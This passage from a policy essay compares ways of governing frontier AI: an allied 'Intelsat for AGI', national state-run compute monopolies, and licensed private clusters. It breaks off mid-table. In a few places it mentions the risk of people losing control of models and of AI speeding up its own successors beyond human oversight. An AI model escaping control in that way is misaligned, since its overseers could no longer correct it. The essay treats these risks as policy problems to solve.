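Two other differences count against the model. The Soviet Union had little reason to compete with Intelsat, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and its rival system started only in 1971 and stayed small, whereas China has strong reasons to build its own AI. The second difference is that the Europeans accepted an unequal bargain in 1964 because they expected to be stronger when they renegotiated it. MacAskill's draft treaty would put off the permanent arrangements until as late as five years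 after AGI, or 2045 if that came sooner, and by then the allies might have much less bargaining power.

### How Intelsat for AGI would work

MacAskill proposes nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip supply chain. He leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, in the hope that this will make China more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

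The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and pay for it in proportion. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Outside countries, companies and individuals could buy another 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal portions and half according to population. A country would keep that status by not attacking members and by not training above 10^27 FLOP without permission. Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI against their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

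The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This could bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for a lead long enough to let the project slow down when the risks are greatest. MAGIC would instead begin with weaker models that its designers could understand.

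Half of the project's compute would sit in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill includes the kill switches and split weights in case the United States tries to take over the project after it has built AGI, though he is unsure that splitting the weights is technically feasible.

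In his summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty in his appendix is more permissive. A member could train above 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approved the run and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would therefore have a monopoly on that one dangerous ability, while other frontier training would be licensed. The draft also sets no limit on the size of private clusters and lets members buy frontier chips.

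Most of the 2026 Claude models fall well below this threshold, so companies could keep making models of that size without permission. Better algorithms could let a model below the threshold automate AI research, the ability MacAskill most wants to confine. The organisation could lower the threshold as methods improved but, as with MAGIC, each cut would be harder to enforce.

### Who would win a vote

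MacAskill wants other countries to have real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core idea, because it makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could pass them even if every other country objected.

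In the summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the "vote share". Companies and individuals may buy equity but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether their equity counts toward the total.

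The answer could determine whether the United States needs anyone else's consent. If all equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 points, and the other founders hold 15 between them. Without votes from non-founders, it would need nearly every other founder to agree, and one refusal could block the decision.

Now suppose that non-voting equity drops out of the total and companies buy the whole 23 per cent. The United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass a major decision alone. The general condition, where *x* is the number of points that drop out, is:

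52 ÷ (100 − *x*) ≥ 2/3, so *x* ≥ 22

The organisation would sell the 23 points in stages. If unsold shares do not count either, the United States would have its two-thirds from the first day, and would keep it until other governments had bought more than one point. Once every point was sold, it would still have two-thirds only if companies had bought nearly all of them, which may be unlikely.

The 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing raises the same difficulty. MacAskill's draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members may receive this equity without a vote. The table shows how the American share changes.

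| Equity that does not count | Total votes | US share | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| The 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In the last two cases, only the founders' consent rule would bind the United States, and the treaty text does not include it. With two-thirds of the votes, the United States could rewrite the organisation's rules, because treaty amendments are major decisions. Other major decisions include the choice of developer, the principles the AI must follow, the release of models and weights, and the judgement that a country has lost its good standing.

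MacAskill warns that his specifics are almost certainly wrong, and says he does not currently plan to pursue the work. The treaty could easily close the gap by restoring the founders' consent or by copying the 1964 rule, which required a fixed share of votes from members other than the United States, however many votes the United States held.

A harder problem is that the draft's list of major decisions omits both starting the next training run and pausing, even though the project's main purpose is to gain time. Members would agree a scaling policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might set conditions for both. The United States would decide how fast to go within that policy.

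### Why governments might join

The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from sharing the project. MacAskill adds that talented Americans may be more willing to work on it, and to put up with its security rules, if one government does not control everything. The allies could also press the United States to share the project by withholding chipmaking equipment, closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on the project or starting a rival, as Europe did when it created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

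Belfield's version of that rival would combine Dutch machines and East Asian chips with British and Canadian researchers, and run on cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts the threat is very credible, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China.

MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity than to expect it to improve itself explosively. An international project is more likely in the second case, where other countries would fear losing all control over their future and might take extreme measures.

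Recent American policy fits neither plan well. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. He was rejecting worldwide rules, which leaves room for a smaller group of countries. His administration has formed one, Pax Silica, to protect AI supply chains. But the under secretary of state Jacob Helberg told its June summit that governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

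In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration that treats protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). This is the closest thing so far to a first step toward an allied project. It would help secure the chips, but it is not an agreement to train models together or to limit American companies.

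Allies have reason to accept an unequal deal because they would otherwise have no say in what the United States builds. They also have reason to distrust such a deal. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the Americans kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

Some of that distrust is visible now. EU countries objected to the American plan to widen Pax Silica, citing vague definitions, a dispute over the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, as Bertuzzi reported in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

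Many allies have asked for oversight instead. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) describes a September statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, Britain and Japan did not. MacAskill's plan lists all seven as founders.

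At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that the proposal produced no binding commitments. A company that wants common standards may still resist handing its best work to a joint project.

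### Whether leaving China out speeds up the race

Two arguments for a single Western project are that it would have no Western rivals and that a longer lead over China might give it time to be careful. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine both in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that racing within the West would fall, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Rivalry also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

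The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's compute could speed up its leading project, and a project that is a year ahead can pause for six months and keep its lead. Going faster early might therefore reduce the pressure to race later, when the systems are more dangerous. MacAskill gives the same reason for funding larger training runs.

But China could centralise too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, a lead of six months. If pooling cut the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, the lead would double to a year. If China then cut its own time by a quarter, to 22.5 months, the American lead would shrink to four and a half months. Cutting its time by a fifth would be enough for China to keep the gap at six months. Hadshar and Davidson think China might well centralise faster and more efficiently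 than the West.

Their other arguments also count against the merger. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, and would try harder to steal its models. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would intensify, but they have little confidence in this. They would change their minds if China lacked the compute to speed up, or if American centralisation went unusually well. They also think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

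Their argument applies to any single Western project, but sharing the project with allies could make it less threatening. Belfield points out that one leader could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to take part. The partners would have to tell each other when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could share some of this information with China to reassure it.

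An allied project would also control more of the chip supply than the United States could alone. Belfield accepts that such a project would further exclude China from the frontier. He thinks a state that cannot win the race can only accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten coercion, which could go as far as strikes on data centres.

In China, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) dismissed even the modest Pax Silica declaration as political. One newspaper article is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real attempt at monopoly. There may also be room to negotiate, because Xi Jinping called at the Shenzhen talks for AI to remain under human control (Benton, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

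Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last. China would watch the alliance take the newest chips for several years before anyone offered it assurances, and it would have to decide early whether to race. His design doesn't seem to require that order, since the partnership could share evidence about its pilot run.

MacAskill would make China a modest offer at the start. If every country were in good standing, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity, nearly all of it for its population. In return, it would need the organisation's permission for its largest training runs. Even if it bought all 23 percentage points of equity on sale, it would hold about a quarter of the votes, less than the third needed to block a major decision.

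## National state-run facilities

A government that cannot agree terms with its allies could still take sole charge of the large AI clusters on its own territory. It would need only money to run public clusters and a law banning private ones above a certain size. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 American officials would be debating a state-led AGI programme, and that they would choose to have one. American officials are now debating public ownership, but mostly of shares in AI companies.

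### The case for a state monopoly

States do not let companies own nuclear warheads, and the same reasoning might apply to an AI model that could run a major cyberattack or help someone design a pathogen. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that billionaires should not control. He objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic under which, on his reading, regulators would step in only when a model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Ackerman thinks the public cannot tell whether such people are sincere or are talking up their companies before a share sale, and should not trust the companies' owners either way.

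Hubinger's forecast is a reason to restrict AI, but it does not show who should own it. A state laboratory that trained the same model in the same way would run the same risk. The argument for public ownership also depends on a government working more carefully than a private company.

A government has no investors waiting for a return. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the founders of both companies feared what firms like Google would do with AI, and that the same market incentives then co-opted them. A state laboratory with the only large cluster in the country could pause, as MAGIC could, because it would have no commercial rivals at home.

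Governments hurry for other reasons, though. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but most kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and they tested their first weapon that July. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to offer multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI projects priority for supplies. Companies would have done much of the work, and private clusters would have stayed legal.

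A state can also protect a laboratory in ways a company cannot, such as checking staff against police and intelligence files, posting soldiers at the gate and imprisoning spies. Belfield ranks national projects best for security against theft but worst for the risks of racing, conflict and misuse.

### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The United States has run a monopoly of this kind before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a civilian Atomic Energy Commission the "exclusive owner" of every plant that could make bomb material in quantity, and gave it ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Companies could operate the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections and its safety and security rules. Nobody could see secret data until the FBI had investigated them, and a spy who meant to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

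Congress let private researchers keep small plants, as long as the Commission judged that they could not make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". A cap on cluster size similarly limits the rate of computation, so that nobody can quickly reach a dangerous total.

However, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a cap on cluster size would have to fall by a factor of about 6,600 over eight years, the length of time the 1946 rules lasted.

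The Commission also had to supply enough material for widespread independent research, in amounts too small for a weapon. The AI equivalent would be time on the state's cluster, rationed so that no user could reach the training limit. Congress also forbade anyone to take part in making bomb material abroad. A ban on private AI clusters would need a similar rule, or American companies could build them in the Gulf or Scandinavia instead.

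The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took property from hardly anyone, because the army had paid for the atomic plants during the war and the president mostly had to transfer them from one public body to another. Congress also treated the arrangement as provisional. An international agreement would override any part of the act that conflicted with it, and the United States was then proposing international ownership of atomic work. Once a civilian use became practical, the Atomic Energy Commission had to report on it to the president, who would pass the report to Congress. The Commission could issue licences 90 days later.

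### Why Congress loosened the monopoly

| Who could own it | After 1946 | After 1954 | After 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Government | Government | Government |
| Plants that make bomb material in quantity | Government | Government | Government |
| Power reactors | Government | Companies, under licence | Companies, under licence |
| Reactor fuel | Government | Government, which leased it out | Companies, under licence |

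An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium, and the 1946 act barred commercial licences for any activity that did so, so no company could own a useful nuclear power station. By the early 1950s this ban looked harder to justify. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the monopoly no longer kept other countries from having the weapon. Engineers expected reactors to generate cheap electricity, and the Eisenhower administration wanted private money to help pay for them before other countries took the lead.

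The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence but kept the fuel in government hands. Ten years later, the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) let companies own the fuel too, while expressly preserving the government's power to regulate. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress also struck out its earlier finding that government title to the material was essential to national defence.

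The U.S. government kept a role in nuclear power. In 1957 Congress capped reactor owners' liability for accidents and promised up to $500 million of public money, because private insurers would not cover the full risk. The government also kept the uranium enrichment plants that private power stations relied on for decades, and sold the enrichment business only in 1998. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the government is still the exclusive owner of production plants, except those it licenses.

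The state's nuclear monopoly lasted longest at the most dangerous stage, which companies did not need to own. The equivalent for AI would resemble one option in Belfield's plan, in which the state trains the largest models and licensed companies run them. But reactor fuel is much easier to control than a model. A power station uses up its fuel, inspectors can weigh what goes in and comes out, and fuel for an ordinary reactor is too weakly enriched for a bomb. A company that held a model's weights could copy them or train them further, and a model good enough to design medicines may already have many of the capabilities a weapon-maker wants.

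A state monopoly on large AI clusters would also be harder to sustain politically than the one on reactors. In 1954 nobody was making money from nuclear power, yet the prospect of an industry was enough to end the reactor monopoly after eight years. AI companies already have customers, investors and lobbyists who would press for exemptions from the start. Supporters of a state monopoly can fairly reply that Congress opened up reactors when regulators had some way to separate civilian work from weapons work. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a general-purpose model. The history therefore supports a temporary monopoly better than a permanent one, and suggests that Congress should write the conditions for ending it into the original law.

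### The American argument in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders has the most detailed plan for public ownership. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock that would go into a public fund. Wu (2026) notes in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that the bill covers companies from AI developers to chip manufacturers. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, reports that it also covers data-centre and computing firms with more than $200 million in gross receipts, so the public would own half of many of the companies that hold the large clusters.

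The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. But the same companies would still operate the clusters, and none of the bill's main provisions bans a private cluster of any size.

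Public ownership of half a company might still let the government block a larger training run. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says he wants voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that the public's directors could block harmful decisions. The board seats matter because half the stock may not carry half the votes. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If Meta doubled its number of shares and gave all the new ones, with one vote each, to the public fund, the fund would own half the company but have only about 32 per cent of the votes, against roughly 41 per cent for Zuckerberg.

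Donald Trump prefers a "partnership". Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that officials and AI executives have discussed companies voluntarily giving the government shares, with the returns perhaps going to households. OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), which would bring in money but very little control. The government has also been buying into other industries. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which it now holds equity, and sees these stakes as bids for control with no plan to sell.

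Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and government equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that both replace competition with political decisions, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. People who want large training runs to slow down will not mind if less competition means slower development. Thierer's worry about officials choosing which technical approaches to develop is harder to dismiss, because if a state monopoly backed the wrong safety method, there would be no rival laboratory to expose the mistake.

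David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, warns in a passage quoted by Ma that a central government AI would have "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". He expects officials to use it for surveillance and to enforce approved opinions. Conflicts over military use give this some weight. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the state had owned the laboratory, there would have been no company to refuse, which would help a would-be dictator.

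Law professor Ilya Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they want a president like Trump in control of AI. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he argues that the government should restrict dangerous uses of AI without taking ownership of AI firms. Restricting uses would do little to address the concern that the danger begins during training, before there are any users.

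### Moving private clusters into state hands

The simplest way for the US government to acquire large AI clusters is to buy them with money from Congress. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, which would cost about $630 billion at the H100 price of about $31,000 that Scher and colleagues report. This estimate is rough because newer chips cost more, old ones lose value quickly, and the state would also need buildings and power. But Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November, so buying the clusters would cost far less than buying the companies.

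Owners could refuse to sell. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using the act to set up a public cloud-computing service, but this would add a public cluster without removing the private ones. The executive also has weak authority to buy shares. According to Lawfare, when senators asked for the legal basis of the Pentagon's equity stakes, an official promised to send it but would not say when. Senator Jack Reed noted that the act does not mention equity.

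**Compulsory taking.** The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro explains that this covers company stock as well as land. The president would probably need Congress's approval. Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no power to do so. In an earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman wrote that the Defense Production Act once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. He suggests restoring it.

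Ackerman has since written in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, which the Fifth Amendment rules out for a solvent company. Somin thinks Sanders's plan has the same defect, because calling a seizure of stock a tax does not make it one. He cites a Supreme Court ruling that New York took property by requiring a building's owner to accept a small cable box on the roof. The chips themselves would have similar protection, since the court held in 2015 that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop.

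A ban might cost the government less than a seizure. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even though it did not compensate people who already owned some. By the same reasoning, Congress could perhaps forbid private clusters above a certain size and then buy the surplus chips cheaply from owners who could no longer use them together. A court might treat the two steps as a single taking, especially if the government was the only lawful buyer. In 1946 Congress avoided this dispute by promising compensation to anyone who owned bomb material.

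The government could also try to take control of a company without paying for all of it. In Porcaro's example, buying every share of a company costs $200 million, but buying 51 per cent costs $102 million and gives control. Under Anthropic's planned structure, one special share would appoint most of the board and another would carry 50.1 per cent of the votes, but neither would have any claim on the company's economic value. Seizing those two shares might cost far less than $1.4 trillion, though Porcaro expects lawsuits, a sceptical court and perhaps an exodus of engineers. The government would gain Anthropic's models, but not necessarily the clusters, because the company has rented much of its computing power from Amazon and Google.

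Insolvency would make a takeover much cheaper, since shares in a bankrupt company may be worth almost nothing. Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in if the markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, and in an earlier article Ackerman proposed receivership when the AI bubble bursts. But a crash could come at any time, and its timing would have little to do with how dangerous the models had become.

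The state could own the cluster and pay the company that built it to keep running it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its plants. This would keep experienced teams in place and avoid buying the whole company. But the company would have to agree. Rozenshtein thinks that what the Defense Production Act can force an AI company to do depends on the exact demand, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans forced labour, would let engineers quit regardless of what their employer had signed. They would find no comparable cluster elsewhere in the country, but they could go abroad unless Congress copied the 1946 rule against foreign work. The contractor would also have an advantage over its competitors, which would lose the right to train their largest models.

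### What rival governments would have to believe

A state monopoly in one country does not bind any other country. Other governments would have to decide whether the new facility was meant to restrain AI development or to start a weapons programme. China would have little reason to believe the aim was restraint if the United States took over the clusters after years of talk about a new Manhattan Project, or kept the same generals and contractors in charge of speeding up the work.

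State ownership does have one diplomatic advantage. At present, a president who promised to pause American AI would need laws or agreements to bind several companies. A government that owned every large cluster in the country could order the halt itself, and could not blame a private laboratory if the promise failed. Rivals would still have to believe that the government had no hidden cluster and would keep its promise when the next model looked useful to its armed forces.

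Secrecy would make a national facility's claims harder for foreign governments to believe. They can now learn a good deal about a company's models by buying access, testing them and hiring people who worked on them. A military laboratory might not sell access or let its staff leave. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred Americans from sharing even industrial atomic knowledge with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, partly because the act shut Britain out. By the time the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, Britain and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons.

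## Licensed private clusters

In 1954, after eight years of state monopoly, Congress let American companies own nuclear reactors under licence. A government could license large AI clusters from the start, with companies owning and running the clusters and a regulator deciding what the companies could train and release. Licensing is the main alternative to a public facility because it addresses many of the same dangers using companies, buildings and staff that already exist.

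### The case for private owners

A company that owns its cluster can refuse a government order, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when the Pentagon wanted its AI for autonomous weapons. The government can deny the company a license, and a court can overrule either of them. In a state facility, the government writes the rules, runs the machines and decides how to use them. Several companies can also check each other, since an engineer who objects to one laboratory's practices can take a job at another.

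Competition should lower prices. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if several companies build AGI, they may compete away much of the profit that a monopoly would keep.

Whether competition also makes AI safer is more disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so leads others to race. He thinks the company's influence on safety doesn't justify this because the standard Anthropic sets is far too low.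 He adds that a company can have this influence without being the leader, as Amodei concedes.

Licensing would keep experienced teams together, and Bostrom observed in 2025 that no government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier AI project. The state would also not have to buy or seize anything, and it could still take over the clusters later if licensing failed, unless a company had become too powerful by then.

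### How a licence would work

Haydn Belfield describes a licensing regime in the first part of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, before he turns to his allied partnership. He starts from reporting duties that existed in 2024, some of them under an American executive order that Donald Trump has since revoked, and makes them stricter in stages. A company that wanted to train a frontier model would go through these steps:

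1. **Notice.** The company tells the government about any planned run above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 FLOP.
2. **Safety case.** It submits a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already do this. The case covers the abilities and risks the company expects, its security and its plans for testing. In time the regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.
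3. **Security.** The company shows how it protects the model weights. Belfield uses a scale from SL1 to SL5 devised by RAND, an American research institute. In 2024 no company had reached SL3, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Reaching SL4 or SL5, which would protect against hostile states, might take help from the intelligence services.
4. **Usage reports and audits.** Large data centres report how they use their chips, without revealing whose work it is. An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. Later, inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the chips and compare what they found with the reports.
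5. **Release.** Independent testers examine the finished model. If they aren't satisfied, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before anyone may use it.
6. **Penalties.** The regulator halts any run that breaks the rules and may punish both the laboratory and the data centre. A company that refuses oversight loses the right to gather large numbers of the newest chips.

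Belfield expects the burden to be small, because only five to ten very large companies could afford frontier training, each would do it once or twice a year, and smaller developers would notice no difference.

The last penalty would work slowly, since a company cut off from new chips could keep training on the ones it had. The regulator would therefore need a quicker sanction, such as ordering the data centre's operator to shut down the cluster. A larger problem is the threshold, which Belfield expected to rise. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the company would not even have had to give notice of those runs. But a licensing regime can lower its threshold more easily than MAGIC could, because a firm that crosses it has to file papers rather than stop work.

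### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In his essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law with five elements. Parekh (2026) describes them in detail in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry.

Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before any customer sees it. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and national-security dangers and for signs that people could lose control of them. The government could block a training run or a release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Outside evaluators with much the same access as employees would work inside the laboratories, as bank examiners do in large banks.

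The fourth element is a speed limit. AI can already help build its successors, and if each generation sped up the next, development could become too fast for people to oversee. Amodei would therefore make a company wait before using a new frontier model to develop later ones, and he suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

Some arithmetic shows what the length of the wait does. If each model needs its predecessor's help, then:

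generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a successor + days of waiting)

If AI cut the time needed to build a model to 30 days, a company could go through about twelve generations a year with no required wait between them, eight with a 14-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four a year however fast building became. The rule would not limit how much better each generation was, and the company could keep using the previous model for research during the wait. Someone would also have to distinguish work on the next model from ordinary programming, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the company.

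Amodei calls the fifth element pacing the frontier. He considered limiting the compute companies could use to make models more capable, but now prefers to let a qualified agency block any model that reaches a set level of ability without matching safety and security. Parekh calls the combination of this rule and the power to stop training "something close to a license to train".

A limit on ability targets the danger directly, and developers cannot evade it with better algorithms. But Belfield chose compute because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, so an agency deciding before a run would have to rely on a forecast. The two approaches could be combined, using compute to determine who must apply and tests during training to determine who may continue. Nobody has yet settled the levels of ability or the safeguards each would require.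 Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more generally that no one knows how pacing would work in practice.

Existing law is much weaker. California, New York and Illinois require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Open Global Investment

A licence gives the public some control over private AI, but only in the country that issues it. Bostrom would address this by letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies. He calls this Open Global Investment and says the present situation already approximates it. He isn't very confident in the model, but he wants people to compare it with more radical ones.

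In Bostrom's fullest example, one publicly listed American company leads the work. Foreign governments, including those of rival states, may buy shares up to a limit, such as 20 per cent for any one country. The United States promises not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it, and the company spreads its data centres over several countries to make it harder to seize. The American government can still regulate the company, and can halt more advanced models until they meet safety standards. Bostrom also allows for a version with several competing companies, and does not choose between the two. The single-company version would give up one of the main advantages of private ownership, because the company would have no independent competitors.

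He compares the model with the best-known public designs:

- **A national Manhattan Project** would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who are not American. Other powers would have more reason to build their own AI, because they would have no share in the profits.
- **An international body on the lines of CERN, or run by the United Nations,** could include more people than shareholding does. But the states that hold power now might not agree to it, setting it up could take many years, and staff from nearly 200 countries would be hard to screen for spies.
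- **Intelsat** would also need a new treaty organisation, whereas the law on shares and property already exists. Bostrom thinks this matters most if AGI is close.

He concedes that a joint international project might be better at reassuring rivals through arms-control agreements.

Bostrom supports the claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is therefore less unequal, though both distributions are extremely unequal. Most people in poor countries own no shares and would have no direct stake under either arrangement. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would do more for them, because it would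 reserve some equity for every country in good standing.

Owning shares also need not bring influence. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with a thousand. If founders' shares made up 1 per cent of the stock and the rest were ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says that ideally both votes and profits should be spread widely. Under the structure planned for Anthropic's recent stock market listing, however, one special share held most of the votes, so a foreign investor could buy part of the profits but very little control.

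Bostrom wants wealthy and powerful people to hold shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. But these shareholders would lose money whenever a regulator stopped a training run, and they could use their influence to oppose that too.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of licensing describe two ways this could happen, each needing a different remedy.

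In one form of regulatory capture, the leading companies ask for costly rules that newcomers cannot meet. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A compute threshold set high enough weakens this objection, because start-ups stay below it. A public monopoly would shut out newcomers completely.

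The other kind is weak rules, which companies write for themselves. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October 2026, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. It was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of the House of Representatives, which would set standards for evaluators. The draft differs a good deal from the essay that Amodei published six weeks later:

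| | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
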